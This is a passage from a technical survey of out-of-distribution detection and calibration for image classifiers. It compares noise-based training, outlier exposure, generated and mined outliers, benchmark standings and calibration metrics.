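The row for adversarial noise shows that CEDA can lower confidence on noise without lowering it on nearby inputs. On CIFAR-10, its network gave noise the minimum confidence, but a search near that noise raised confidence to 98.5%. ACET kept it at 11.2%. On MNIST, confidence on adversarial noise was 10.2% with CEDA and 16.2% with ACET, so ACET's search during training is not always worth the extra computation.

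ACET also lowered confidence on adversarial examples, test images that an attacker has altered slightly. Hein and colleagues had not expected this, because such images lie close to real ones and the network had never trained on them. Average confidence on altered CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 100% to 63%. Confidence still could not be used to tell altered photographs from untouched ones, since the AUROC was 51%, about the same as guessing. For house numbers, the AUROC was 78%.

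### Why noisy photographs failed as outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues had less success when they used images distorted with noise as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and detected new kinds of OOD input no better than before. They say again in their discussion that adding Gaussian noise to the training images does not teach a network about unseen anomalies when the in-distribution data are complex. They give no figures for these trials.

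For unfamiliar photographs, this agrees with the CEDA results, in which confidence hardly changed on three of the four real test sets. The results for house numbers conflict, and the difference between the two kinds of noise image may explain why.

A photograph with added noise still shows its original object, so only the grain separates it from a clean training image. Grain is very easy to detect. In a patch of sky where neighbouring pixels differ by about 0.02, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes them differ by about 0.14. A single filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour can therefore recognise every outlier once the size of its output is averaged over the image. The network can satisfy the loss by giving uniform predictions whenever it finds grain. A clean picture of a house number has no grain, so what the network has learned doesn't apply to it.

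CEDA's noise images are blurred to remove the grain, which leaves smooth images with colour and contrast but no recognisable shape. The network therefore has to rely on something broader than roughness to tell them from images of objects. House numbers are also mostly smooth, with a few strokes on a plain background, and contain none of the animals or vehicles that a CIFAR-10 network is trained to recognise. Low confidence on the noise could plausibly carry over to house numbers, but not to a photograph of a wolf, whose fur, legs and outline are much like a dog's.

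This account is an inference. Hein and colleagues blur the noise to give it more low-frequency structure, but they report no comparison with unblurred noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues provide indirect support. They trained a network to tell CIFAR-10 from unblurred uniform noise, and it did no better than guessing on other OOD inputs. However, that network had a different loss and no classes to learn. Training the same classifier on the same noise with and without the blur would test the account directly.

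ACET forces the network to learn a wider neighbourhood of the noise than CEDA does, but its average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs was still 76.4%. This suggests that narrow memorisation of the noise does not fully explain CEDA's failure on photographs. The noise itself seems to contain too little information about what separates a familiar photograph from an unfamiliar one.

### Targets that depend on the amount of noise

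Hendrycks and colleagues cite Hafner and colleagues for the idea of distorting training inputs. The flight-delay tests described earlier used Hafner and colleagues' 2018 regression method, noise contrastive priors. The method adds Gaussian noise to training inputs or, if the inputs are categories, switches some of them at random. It assumes that high uncertainty near the boundary of the training data will spread to the space beyond.

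The target for a noisy input is a wide normal distribution centred on the original answer. If a flight was 20 minutes late, the network should predict about 20 minutes for a noisy version of that flight, but with a large margin of error. Like a soft label, this target keeps the information that remains after the noise is added. Hafner and colleagues compare the noisy inputs to pseudo-data, which are invented observations that the network fits along with the real ones to encode a prior belief.

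A one-dimensional sine curve, with training data in only two separate bands, illustrates the method. An ordinary network was overconfident outside the bands, while a Bayesian network trained with the noisy inputs gave smooth and suitably wide margins of error there.

The number of input dimensions probably explains much of why noise worked here but failed on images. With a single feature, noise can only move an input along one axis, and every unfamiliar input also lies on that axis. A photograph has thousands of pixel values, and independent noise moves it towards static and almost never towards another photograph. Hafner and colleagues left image classification to future work and suggested correlated noise for it, such as blends of two training images.

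*Guided Uncertainty Learning Using a Post-Hoc Evidential Meta-Model* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025) introduces GUIDE, a method that applies a graded target to noisy images. GUIDE attaches a small second network to a trained classifier, whose weights stay fixed. The second network takes the classifier's internal features as input and outputs a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities.

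GUIDE begins training by tracing the classifier's output back through its layers to measure how much each layer and each pixel contributed. It uses the layers that together account for most of the contribution. It then makes increasingly corrupted copies of every training image by setting pixels to black or white, starting with those that mattered most to the prediction. Training uses mostly clean or lightly corrupted copies at first and mostly heavily corrupted ones later.

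The target moves from the original label towards the uniform distribution as the corruption grows. If s is the share of corrupted pixels and c is the probability that the original classifier still gives to the true class, the weight on the uniform distribution is

$$\tilde{s} = s\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}c^2\right)$$

and the original label gets the remaining weight. Suppose there are ten classes and half of the pixels are corrupted. If the classifier still gives the true class 90%, the target for that class is 73%. If the classifier gives it only 10%, the target is 55%. The formula thus sets the soft labels automatically, so nobody has to choose one for each level of damage.

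Barker and colleagues compared GUIDE with the unmodified classifier and with EMM, a similar, earlier add-on network. They also trained EMM on GUIDE's corrupted images, but without GUIDE's graded targets or loss. The table gives average AUROC over ten trials.

| Labelled data | OOD images | Classifier alone | EMM | EMM with corrupted images | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 84% | 78% | 73% | 95% |
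| MNIST | Japanese characters | 88% | 90% | 83% | 97% |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 85% | 77% | 75% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 82% | 79% | 56% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 70% | 72% | 56% | 72% |
| Flowers | Weeds | 67% | 70% | 66% | 82% |

Adding corrupted images without the graded targets made EMM worse in all six comparisons. Barker and colleagues attribute this to the lack of guidance about how uncertain the network should be on corrupted views. The comparison changes both the loss and the target, so it does not show how much each contributed.

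With the graded targets, the gains were again uneven. GUIDE improved the detection of house numbers by 7 points but of CIFAR-100 photographs by only 1 point, and for CIFAR-100 the 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlap. Directing the noise at the most informative pixels evidently did not make unfamiliar photographs much easier to detect.

GUIDE also lowered accuracy on the harder datasets. On CIFAR-10, reported accuracy in the house-number comparison fell from 93.3% for the classifier alone to 88.5% with GUIDE, and on flowers it fell from 99.1% to 90.8%. The preprint still describes in-distribution performance as preserved. The conference version from August 2026, *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, repeats that description and the preprint's main detection figures.

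### Noise before any data

Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, train a network on pure noise first, and then on real images in the ordinary way. They took the idea from biology, where spontaneous brain activity shapes neural circuits before birth.

Their procedure has two stages:

1. Draw each input value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and draw a label at random from the ten classes. Train on these pairs, with new inputs and new labels at every step.
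2. Train on labelled photographs alone, with the usual loss.

The labels in the first stage are unrelated to the inputs, so accuracy stays at the chance level of 10%. The loss still falls, because a network with random starting weights does not give uniform predictions. If its ten logits for some input are spread like ten typical draws from a standard normal distribution, the softmax gives the top class a probability of 32% before the network has learned anything, and the average loss against random labels is 2.68. The loss reaches its minimum of 2.30 when all ten logits are equal.

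Fresh random labels give the same average gradient as a uniform target, so this stage is outlier exposure without any in-distribution data. CEDA trains the network to be confident on photographs and uncertain on noise, which encourages it to find a cue that separates them. Cheon and Paik's first stage uses only noise, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is to make the logits nearly equal for every input. Confidence on photographs and house numbers did fall during this stage, before the network had trained on either.

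A network that gives every class 10% is also perfectly calibrated, though trivially, because it is right 10% of the time. Cheon and Paik find that if a network trains on noise first, its confidence and accuracy then rise together as it trains on photographs. In a network without the noise stage, confidence starts above accuracy.

The starting point may still matter after training because, with few training images, much of a network's output on a new image may be left over from its random starting weights. This can add confidence that the data do not support. Training on noise first would remove most of this effect. If this explanation is right, the benefit should be greatest for large networks with little data, which is where Cheon and Paik found the greatest benefit.

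The networks were fully connected, with two to six layers and 256 units per layer. They were trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 containing 500 to 32,000 images, with 1,000 in the main experiments. Each comparison covered ten networks with the noise stage and ten without it.

The noise stage reduced calibration error at every depth and training-set size Cheon and Paik tried. In the main experiment, the gap between average confidence and accuracy was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero (P = 0.131), though with only ten networks a small gap could remain. Accuracy also improved, which might have fully explained the better calibration, so they also compared networks at points in training where their accuracy was equal. The networks pretrained on noise were still better calibrated.

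The OOD detection test used images of house numbers. Networks pretrained on noise had lower confidence on these images, closer to 10%, and higher AUROC (P < 0.001). The low P-value shows that the improvement was consistent across networks, but it doesn't measure the size of the improvement. House numbers are also the only test set of real images on which CEDA helped a CIFAR-10 classifier, so success on them is weak evidence of success on unfamiliar photographs.

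Unlike outlier exposure, the noise stage needs no outlier set and no penalty weight. Training on noise ends before training on labelled data begins, so the two never push the same prediction in different directions at once. But nothing in the second stage keeps confidence low on unfamiliar inputs. The networks use ReLU units, so the theorem about high confidence far from the data still applies to them.

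Setting the last layer's weights and biases to zero is a simpler way to start at 10%, because every logit is then zero and every class gets equal probability. Cheon and Paik compare pretrained networks with ordinary ones, so their comparison cannot show whether noise training does more than zeroing the last layer would. They regard random initialisation as a key cause of overconfidence in general. Their results fit that view for small datasets, but the pressure towards higher confidence that Guo and colleagues described also acts on a network that starts with equal probabilities.

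Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they did not test the method on real applications or standard benchmarks, and that their tasks and networks were small compared with current systems. They expect it to work for any model that outputs probabilities, including language models.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work on 9 April 2026 under a new title, *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, with a News & Views commentary, *Learning to be uncertain before learning from data*. The first stage is now called a "warm-up". *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2026), a press release from the researchers' university, KAIST, repeats the preprint's main claims that confidence is near chance after the warm-up, that confidence and accuracy agree more closely after training, and that OOD detection improves.

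KAIST also expects the method to help initialise nearly all deep learning models, and links overconfidence at initialisation to false statements by generative AI. The preprint's experiments are much more limited than these claims, and their largest training set was smaller than the full CIFAR-10. A language model also trains on so much text that little of its random starting state may survive.

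## Real, generated and selected outliers

Training on noise hardly changed a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on unfamiliar photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues used real photographs as outliers instead. Later researchers have tried to improve on a random sample of photographs by generating outliers, selecting the hardest ones, or altering the features the network computes from them.

### What real photographs achieved

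Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers for five image datasets. For house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, which contains very small photographs scraped from the web. The resolution of these photographs was too low for the other two datasets, Tiny ImageNet and Places365, so for those they used ImageNet-22K, which covers about 22,000 kinds of object. Places365 contains 1.8 million photographs of scenes in 365 categories. Fine-tuning lasted five passes through the labelled data for Places365 and ten for the other datasets.

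They tested each classifier on eight or nine kinds of OOD image, including noise, textures and photographs from other datasets. The table gives averages over these test sets and ten runs. FPR95 here is the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags as OOD when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD images.

| Labelled data | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
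|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The gains were smallest for near-OOD images. With the CIFAR-10 classifier, the false alarm rate fell from 29% to 5% when the OOD images were house numbers, but only from 44% to 28% when they were CIFAR-100 photographs. With the CIFAR-100 classifier and CIFAR-10 photographs, it fell from 65% to 62%, and AUROC rose by 0.3 points. The Places365 classifier did not improve on scenes from 69 categories outside its list. Its false alarm rate was 87.3% before fine-tuning and 87.5% after.

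The outliers did not have to resemble the OOD test images. The house-number classifier trained with photographs of natural scenes and objects as outliers, yet its false alarms on icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

Part of the remaining error came from the detection score. Confidence depends only on the largest probability, whereas the uniform target applies to all of them. Suppose a classifier with 200 classes gives its top class 30% on two images. On an ambiguous familiar image, the other 70% may go to four similar classes, leaving almost nothing for the remaining 195. On an outlier, it may be spread over all 199. Both predictions have the same confidence, but the second is much closer to uniform. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored images by the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution instead, average FPR95 fell from 14.0% to 7.5% for Tiny ImageNet and from 28.2% to 19.6% for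 Places365. Changing the score made little difference with only ten classes.

"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" also used outliers to train a model that estimates how probable an image is, instead of classifying it. After training on CIFAR-10 alone, the model usually rated house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 photographs, and its AUROC for detecting them was 16%. Adding a loss that penalized the model unless it rated CIFAR-10 images as more probable than outliers by a set margin raised the AUROC to 76%.

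### How large and how varied the set must be

The original experiments used only about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images because fine-tuning was short. Cutting the set to 50,000 images made a negligible difference, and the variety of the images mattered more than their number.

Hendrycks and colleagues measured this with AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common OOD inputs are. The tests had one OOD image for every five familiar ones, so random guessing would score about 17%.

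A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers had an average AUPR of 78.5%, which rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. Further classes barely helped. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, AUPR was 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with web photographs, although those averages may cover slightly different test sets. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers were the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

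Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so going from ten classes to 30 also triples the number of images unless the sample size is fixed. Hendrycks and colleagues do not mention fixing it, so some of the first gain may come from having more images. The CIFAR-100 result is clearer evidence for variety, because the outliers were 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and that many was ample when the images were varied.

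Lee and colleagues had already found that training on a narrow set of outliers can make a classifier worse at detecting other kinds. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with images of house numbers as the only outliers. AUROC for detecting new house numbers rose from 46.6% to 99.9%, but it fell from 39.6% to 31.8% for Tiny ImageNet photographs and from 40.7% to 34.8% for a set of scene photographs.

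An AUROC below 50% normally means that a detector is worse than guessing. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the classifier rejected 13.6% of Tiny ImageNet photographs before the change and 9.9% after it, while guessing would reject 5%. Detection got worse by both measures, but they give different results for how poor it was before the change.

With the datasets swapped, a house-number classifier that used CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers reached an AUROC of at least 99.9% on every test set, including those it had not trained on. As in the noise experiments, house numbers are a narrow enough category for a network to learn precisely. A CIFAR-10 network that uses house numbers as outliers, however, can exclude them just by recognising digits.

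### Generating images at the edge of the data

Lee and colleagues generated outliers near the edge of the training data using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to tell these from real training images. An ordinary generator learns to produce images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones.

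In their version, the generator's loss has a second term, the KL divergence between the uniform distribution and the classifier's prediction on the generated image. This term moves the images towards regions where the classifier is uncertain, which should lie outside the classes. The first term keeps them close to the training data, so they end up at its edge. Each training step updates the discriminator, then the generator, and finally the classifier, which learns to give uniform predictions on the generated images.

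In an example with two clusters of points in a plane, an ordinary GAN produced points inside the clusters, while the modified one produced points around them. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the method raised the share of OOD scene images that a CIFAR-10 classifier rejected from 14.0% to 39.1%. For a house-number classifier, the share rose from 46.3% to 98.9%. Lee and colleagues chose the training settings using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, so these results relied on some knowledge of the inputs the detector would face.

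The second term also explains why the generator may miss parts of the edge. Suppose a two-class classifier predicts 50% and 50% on one stretch of the edge, but 95% and 5% on another. The KL divergence is zero on the first stretch and 0.83 on the second, so the generator lowers its loss by avoiding the second, even though the classifier needs outliers there because it is still overconfident.

*Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) reversed the generator's objective. The generator is trained to produce images that the classifier labels confidently but the discriminator can tell from training images, and the classifier then learns to be uncertain about them. In the example, the new objective rewards the generator for moving to the second stretch. Once the classifier has flattened its predictions there, the generator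 has to move elsewhere.

When trained on handwritten characters, Lee and colleagues' generator produced whole characters, while the reversed version produced well-formed fragments. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the reversed version improved AUROC by an average of about 12% across three OOD datasets.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared Lee and colleagues' generated outliers with real ones, using the published code with its default settings and one model for every kind of OOD image. For CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier had an FPR95 (the share of familiar images wrongly flagged) of 32.3%, and one trained with the generator had 37.3%. Fine-tuning the second classifier with real outliers lowered its FPR95 to 11.8%. For CIFAR-100, the three figures were 66.6%, 66.2% and 49.0%.

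The generator raised AUROC slightly, from 88.1% to 89.6% for CIFAR-10. It had no access to outside data, whereas the real outliers added information about thousands of other subjects. GANs of that period could not reliably generate larger photographs, so Hendrycks and colleagues left Tiny ImageNet and Places365 out of the comparison.

### Choosing harder outliers

A random sample of real outliers becomes less useful as training proceeds. With ten classes, an outlier that already gets 12% confidence contributes a gradient of only 0.02 for its top class, compared with 0.80 for one that gets 90%. If nearly all the outliers in a batch already get such low confidence, the average gradient is tiny.

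Outlier mining selects outliers that resemble the training data. ATOM, a method from 2021, draws a large pool of outliers before each pass through the data and uses the current network to rank them by this resemblance. It can then skip the highest-ranked outliers and train on the next block. From a pool of 1,000, for example, it might skip the top 125 and use the next 250. One reason to skip some is that the highest-ranked outliers may actually belong to a known class.

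POEM, from 2022, also looks for outliers near the boundary between familiar and OOD images, but accounts for uncertainty about where this boundary lies. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible boundaries, draws one at random in each round and trains on the outliers closest to it. Different draws tend to select different outliers, so the network isn't trained on the same few every time.

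Hendrycks and colleagues tried a simple form of mining that gave difficult outliers more weight. The network became better at detecting the hardest out-of-distribution images but slightly worse at detecting noise, so hard outliers do not completely replace easy ones.

### Working in feature space

Mining can only choose from existing outlier images. In *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) move the training outliers instead. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the loss on unseen OOD inputs exceeds the training loss by at most an amount that grows with the Wasserstein distance between the training outliers and the unseen ones. This distance is the smallest average distance the training outliers would have to move to match the unseen ones.

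Suppose this distance is 5 and the loss can change by at most 0.1 per unit moved. With a penalty weight of 1 and plenty of data, the loss on unseen outliers is at most 0.5 above the training loss. If the network trains on the worst set of outliers within a distance of 2, this limit falls to 0.3. But the training loss rises because the outliers are harder, so training with a larger distance is not always better.

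The algorithm alters the network's internal features rather than pixels. For each outlier, it takes ten steps to raise the loss, with a penalty on the size of the change. It adjusts this penalty to keep the average change near the chosen distance, then trains the network to give uniform predictions on the altered features. Because the features shift during training, the bound motivates the method but doesn't guarantee how the finished network will behave.

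VOS, another method from 2022, needs no outside images. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, draws samples from it and keeps the least likely ones as outliers. With one feature and 10,000 draws, the least likely sample typically lies about 3.9 standard deviations from the class average. These outliers take little computation to produce, but they can only help if unfamiliar images have unusual features. For example, if the network gives a wolf the same features as a dog, no sample in feature space will separate them.

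Wang and colleagues compared these methods on the same network design. The table gives FPR95, here the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. The first two numeric columns are averages over house numbers, textures and three sets of scenes.

| Method | Real outliers | CIFAR-10, five test sets | CIFAR-100, five test sets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
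| Ordinary network, confidence | No | 50.2% | 78.6% | – |
| Ordinary network, energy | No | 33.2% | 69.8% | 50.5% |
| VOS | No | 33.6% | 73.8% | – |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 4.7% | 43.1% | 29.4% |
| ATOM | Yes | 2.8% | 37.8% | – |
| POEM | Yes | 2.8% | 34.8% | 35.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | 2.7% | 29.7% | 25.5% |

VOS did no better than scoring an ordinary network by its energy. All the methods that trained on real outliers did far better, and adding real outliers mattered more than how a method chose or altered them. Mining cut errors further on the five main test sets, but POEM did worse than plain outlier exposure on near-OOD photographs.

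### Outliers from diffusion models

Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, can produce far more realistic outliers than the GANs of 2018. Users can also describe the image they want in words. Dream-OOD, from 2023, learns a feature space tied to text descriptions and generates photorealistic images of unfamiliar things from points in that space.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, used a diffusion model to paint single objects into existing photographs. Their task is object detection, in which a network has to draw a box around each object and name it. A detector trained on cars and pedestrians may draw no box at all around a sheep on the road. They made the training images as follows:

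1. Ask ChatGPT for objects that are unusual in a street. The final list had 90.
2. Choose an object in a street photograph, or an empty patch of road.
3. Have the diffusion model paint an object from the list there.
4. Check the result with a second model that finds objects from a text description, and correct the box.
5. Restore the original image if the diffusion model has simply painted another car, and discard the box if it has painted nothing.

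The fourth and fifth steps matter because diffusion models sometimes don't generate what was requested. The check found 1,307 cases in which a "new" object was another car. Putting the originals back raised the detector's score on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

Ilyas and colleagues label the painted objects as one extra reject class instead of using a uniform target. A uniform target would not be enough here, because it only changes how the detector classifies a box and does not train it to draw one.

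They measured average precision, which combines how many objects the detector finds, how many of its boxes are wrong and how closely the boxes fit. On three sets of real road scenes, the best versions of their detector scored 57.6%, 29.4% and 39.2%, compared with 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7% for the best earlier method. The score on ordinary classes fell by at most about two points.

In a separate test with 557 real obstacles, their detector found 474 but also raised 471 false alarms. A detector trained with VOS found 16. VOS samples the features of boxes the detector has already drawn, so it cannot help with objects the detector has not boxed.

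A quarter of the painted images gave most of the benefit. Average precision on road obstacles was 48.7% with all of them, 46.4% with a quarter and 12.0% with none.

### Separate subspaces for familiar images and outliers

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the real outliers but drops the uniform target. Its method, RecOE, learns two sets of directions in feature space, one along which familiar images vary most and one along which outliers do. It scores a new image by how much better the first set describes its features than the second does.

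Suppose images have two features, both averaging zero in each group, and that familiar images vary mainly in the first feature and outliers mainly in the second. If a new image has features of 0.9 and 0.1, describing it by the first feature alone leaves an error of 0.1², or 0.01, while describing it by the second alone leaves 0.9², or 0.81. The second error is larger by 0.80, so the image counts as familiar. Training adjusts both the network and the directions used to describe each group, so that each group has a small error with its own directions and a large error with the other's.

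Shen and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as the outlier set for CIFAR-10, and a larger version of ImageNet as the outlier set for the standard thousand-class version. The table gives FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted. Mahalanobis++ is a 2025 method that measures how far an image's features lie from those of each class.

| Method | Real outliers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, confidence | No | 52.2% | 75.2% |
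| Mahalanobis++ | No | 19.6% | 49.5% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 13.8% | 61.9% |
| POEM | Yes | 17.8% | 67.8% |
| RecOE | Yes | 4.4% | 36.3% |

On ImageNet, plain outlier exposure did worse than Mahalanobis++, which needs no outliers or retraining. The uniform target evidently leaves much of the information in the features unused. RecOE had its largest advantage on near-OOD images, accepting 41% of them, compared with 63% for the best other method. On far-OOD images, Mahalanobis++ did slightly better, accepting 28% compared with RecOE's 31%.

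POEM outperformed outlier exposure in Wang and colleagues' comparison but did worse in this one. The two comparisons used different outlier sets and training schedules, so the benefit of mining seems to depend on both. Blending outliers with familiar images, a technique for closely related classes, also gave almost no improvement on CIFAR-10 and did worse than plain outlier exposure on ImageNet.

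RecOE's advantage was less clear with a narrower outlier set. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as labelled data and 800 others as outliers, RecOE had a lower FPR95 than outlier exposure (64% against 69%), so it did better at that one threshold. But its AUROC was also lower (81% against 86%), which means it was worse at ranking images overall.

### Diseased apple leaves

Most of these experiments use the same few datasets, but Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested several methods on 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, which a classifier had to label as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The outlier set had only 1,600 photographs of varied subjects. Shah tested the networks on cars, textures and flowers, with flowers as the near-OOD case.

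| Method | Outliers in training | Accuracy | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | No | 93.4% | 48% | 78% | 42% |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | No | 94.2% | 75% | 84% | 79% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 93.6% | 87% | 93% | 83% |
| Energy margin | Yes | 92.3% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Reject class | Yes | 94.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

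Outlier exposure worked well even with this small set, but the energy margin worked better, especially on flowers. Replacing the softmax with a separate output for each class performed nearly as well as outlier exposure on flowers, without using any outliers. These outputs can all be low at once, so the network can in effect assign an input to none of the classes.

Shah treats the reject class as an upper bound and leaves it out of the ranking, arguing that one seldom knows the OOD inputs in advance. But the reject-class model was trained on the same 1,600 outliers as outlier exposure, and these included none of the three test sets. It also started from an earlier stage of training and used a different loss, so its near-perfect score may not come from the reject class alone. Still, the result contrasts with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who found that a reject class detects OOD images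 less well.

Training was also less stable than on the usual benchmarks. With a large penalty weight and a high learning rate, the model gave uniform predictions even on the leaves. Training with outliers from the start, which had worked best for Hendrycks and colleagues on CIFAR-10, did not converge reliably on this smaller dataset, so Shah had to fine-tune an already trained classifier at a reduced learning rate.

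### Benchmark standings

The OpenOOD website, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, has leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The two ImageNet leaderboards also have "full-spectrum" versions, which test whether a detector still accepts familiar objects after a covariate shift.

Wizwand, a separate site that collects benchmark results, also ranks methods by AUROC. Its *near ood detection* ranking puts outlier exposure first on CIFAR-10, with 94.8%, and on the average over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset, with 89.3%. On the ImageNet subset alone, RankOOD, a 2026 method, leads with 85.3%.

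The top-ranked methods for far out-of-distribution (OOD) detection do not use outliers. Wizwand's *far ood detection* lists G-ODIN first on the three-dataset average, with 91.2%, and ASH first on the ImageNet subset, with 93.9%. G-ODIN changes the classifier's last layer, and ASH removes the weaker activations from a trained network.

This order is surprising, since outlier exposure helped least on near-OOD data in the original experiments. The choice of outliers probably explains much of it. For the two CIFAR datasets, the benchmark takes its training outliers from ImageNet, which is also the source of Tiny ImageNet, one of its two near-OOD test sets.

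Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticise the standard test sets more generally, because the choice of datasets is fairly arbitrary and there is no agreed measure of how near an OOD set is to the training data. By 2022, a large pretrained network already had an AUROC of about 96% for separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. When Mukhoti and colleagues generated test images that looked like the training data but showed none of its classes, leading detectors did consistently worse.

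### Do the training outliers overlap the test outliers?

A common objection to outlier exposure is that its results are inflated because the outlier set contains images similar to those in the test. Researchers usually remove direct duplicates. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from 80 Million Tiny Images, and every image in the thousand standard ImageNet classes from ImageNet-22K. But a huge collection of web photographs probably still contains scenes and textures much like those in the test sets.

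Some of the evidence supports the objection. After training on house numbers as outliers, Lee and colleagues' classifier became almost perfect at detecting them but worse at detecting other outlier images. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, the Tiny ImageNet classifier's false alarm rate on photographs from other ImageNet classes fell from 67% to 12%. Its training outliers also came from ImageNet, although from different classes.

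But a shared source does not guarantee a large gain. The Places365 classifier had the same outliers, and its false alarms on ImageNet photographs fell only from 86% to 65%. Both CIFAR datasets are samples from 80 Million Tiny Images, yet the CIFAR classifiers improved least when the OOD images were CIFAR photographs. The classifiers also improved on artificial noise, which is nothing like a web photograph. The CIFAR-10 classifier's false alarms on Gaussian noise fell from 14% to below 1%.

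Ilyas and colleagues tested the objection directly. Of the 90 objects they had painted into street scenes, 20 also appeared in the test sets. They trained one detector without these 20 and another without 20 objects that did not appear in the tests. Average precision on the three test sets was as follows:

| Painted objects | Road obstacles | Road anomalies | Lost cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 48.7% | 26.0% | 32.0% |
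| Without 20 that appear in the tests | 47.2% | 25.8% | 30.5% |
| Without 20 that do not | 48.3% | 25.9% | 31.5% |

Overlap therefore added about one percentage point at most. With a second type of detector, removing the objects that did not appear in the tests hurt performance slightly more than removing those that did, which suggests that losing variety mattered more than losing overlap. Nobody has repeated the original photograph experiments with this kind of control, so the result may not fully apply to them.

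Researchers can no longer repeat those experiments exactly with legitimately available data. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images permanently withdrew it in 2020, after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found racist and misogynistic slurs among its labels. The creators asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies, though Wang and colleagues still used it in 2023. A common replacement is a cleaned subset of 300,000 images. Its makers also removed images from the classes in CIFAR and in two scene datasets common in OOD tests, which reduces the overlap.

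## What uniform targets do to calibration

What counts as good calibration on an OOD input depends on whether a correct label exists for it. In *What classifiers know what they don't?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) distinguish benchmarks where one of the known classes is always right from benchmarks made of classes absent from training.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is given photographs of bottles. None of its ten labels is right, so the ideal confidence is zero. But the highest probability in a softmax over ten classes cannot go below 10%, so even a uniform prediction is too confident by 10 percentage points, compared with 80 points for an ordinary prediction at 80% confidence.

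Suppose the classifier gets 100 foggy photographs of trucks and dogs and labels 70 of them correctly. The right confidence is 70%. If training has lowered its confidence to 12% without changing which class it ranks first, it is underconfident by 58 points. An ordinary classifier with the same accuracy and 85% confidence would be overconfident by only 15. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) reports similar figures for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which was 96.2% accurate on clean photographs and 69.8% accurate on corrupted ones. Its calibration error rose from 1.5% to 14.8%.

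### A test on familiar images and outliers together

Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration on a mixture of familiar images and outliers from no known class, and counted any label given to an outlier as an error. They held back 5,000 labelled training images (10,000 for Tiny ImageNet), trained a classifier on the rest, and fine-tuned a copy of it with outlier exposure. They then used the held-back images to fit a temperature for each classifier, so the comparison is between temperature scaling alone and temperature scaling after outlier exposure.

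Their main measure is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error. To compute it, they sort predictions by confidence into bins of about 100 predictions, square the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, average the squares and take the square root. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. If half of the predictions are in bins with no gap and the other half are in bins with a gap of 40 points, the plain average is 20 points and the RMS error is about 28. They also report the plain average, which they call MAD error.

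A classifier that is right on 90 of 100 inputs and gives all of them 90% confidence has no calibration error by either measure, but its confidence is no help in finding the ten mistakes. The soft F1 score covers this case. With c_i for the confidence of prediction i, and m_i equal to 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, it is

$$\frac{2\sum_i (1-c_i)\,m_i}{\sum_i \bigl[(1-c_i)+m_i\bigr]}$$

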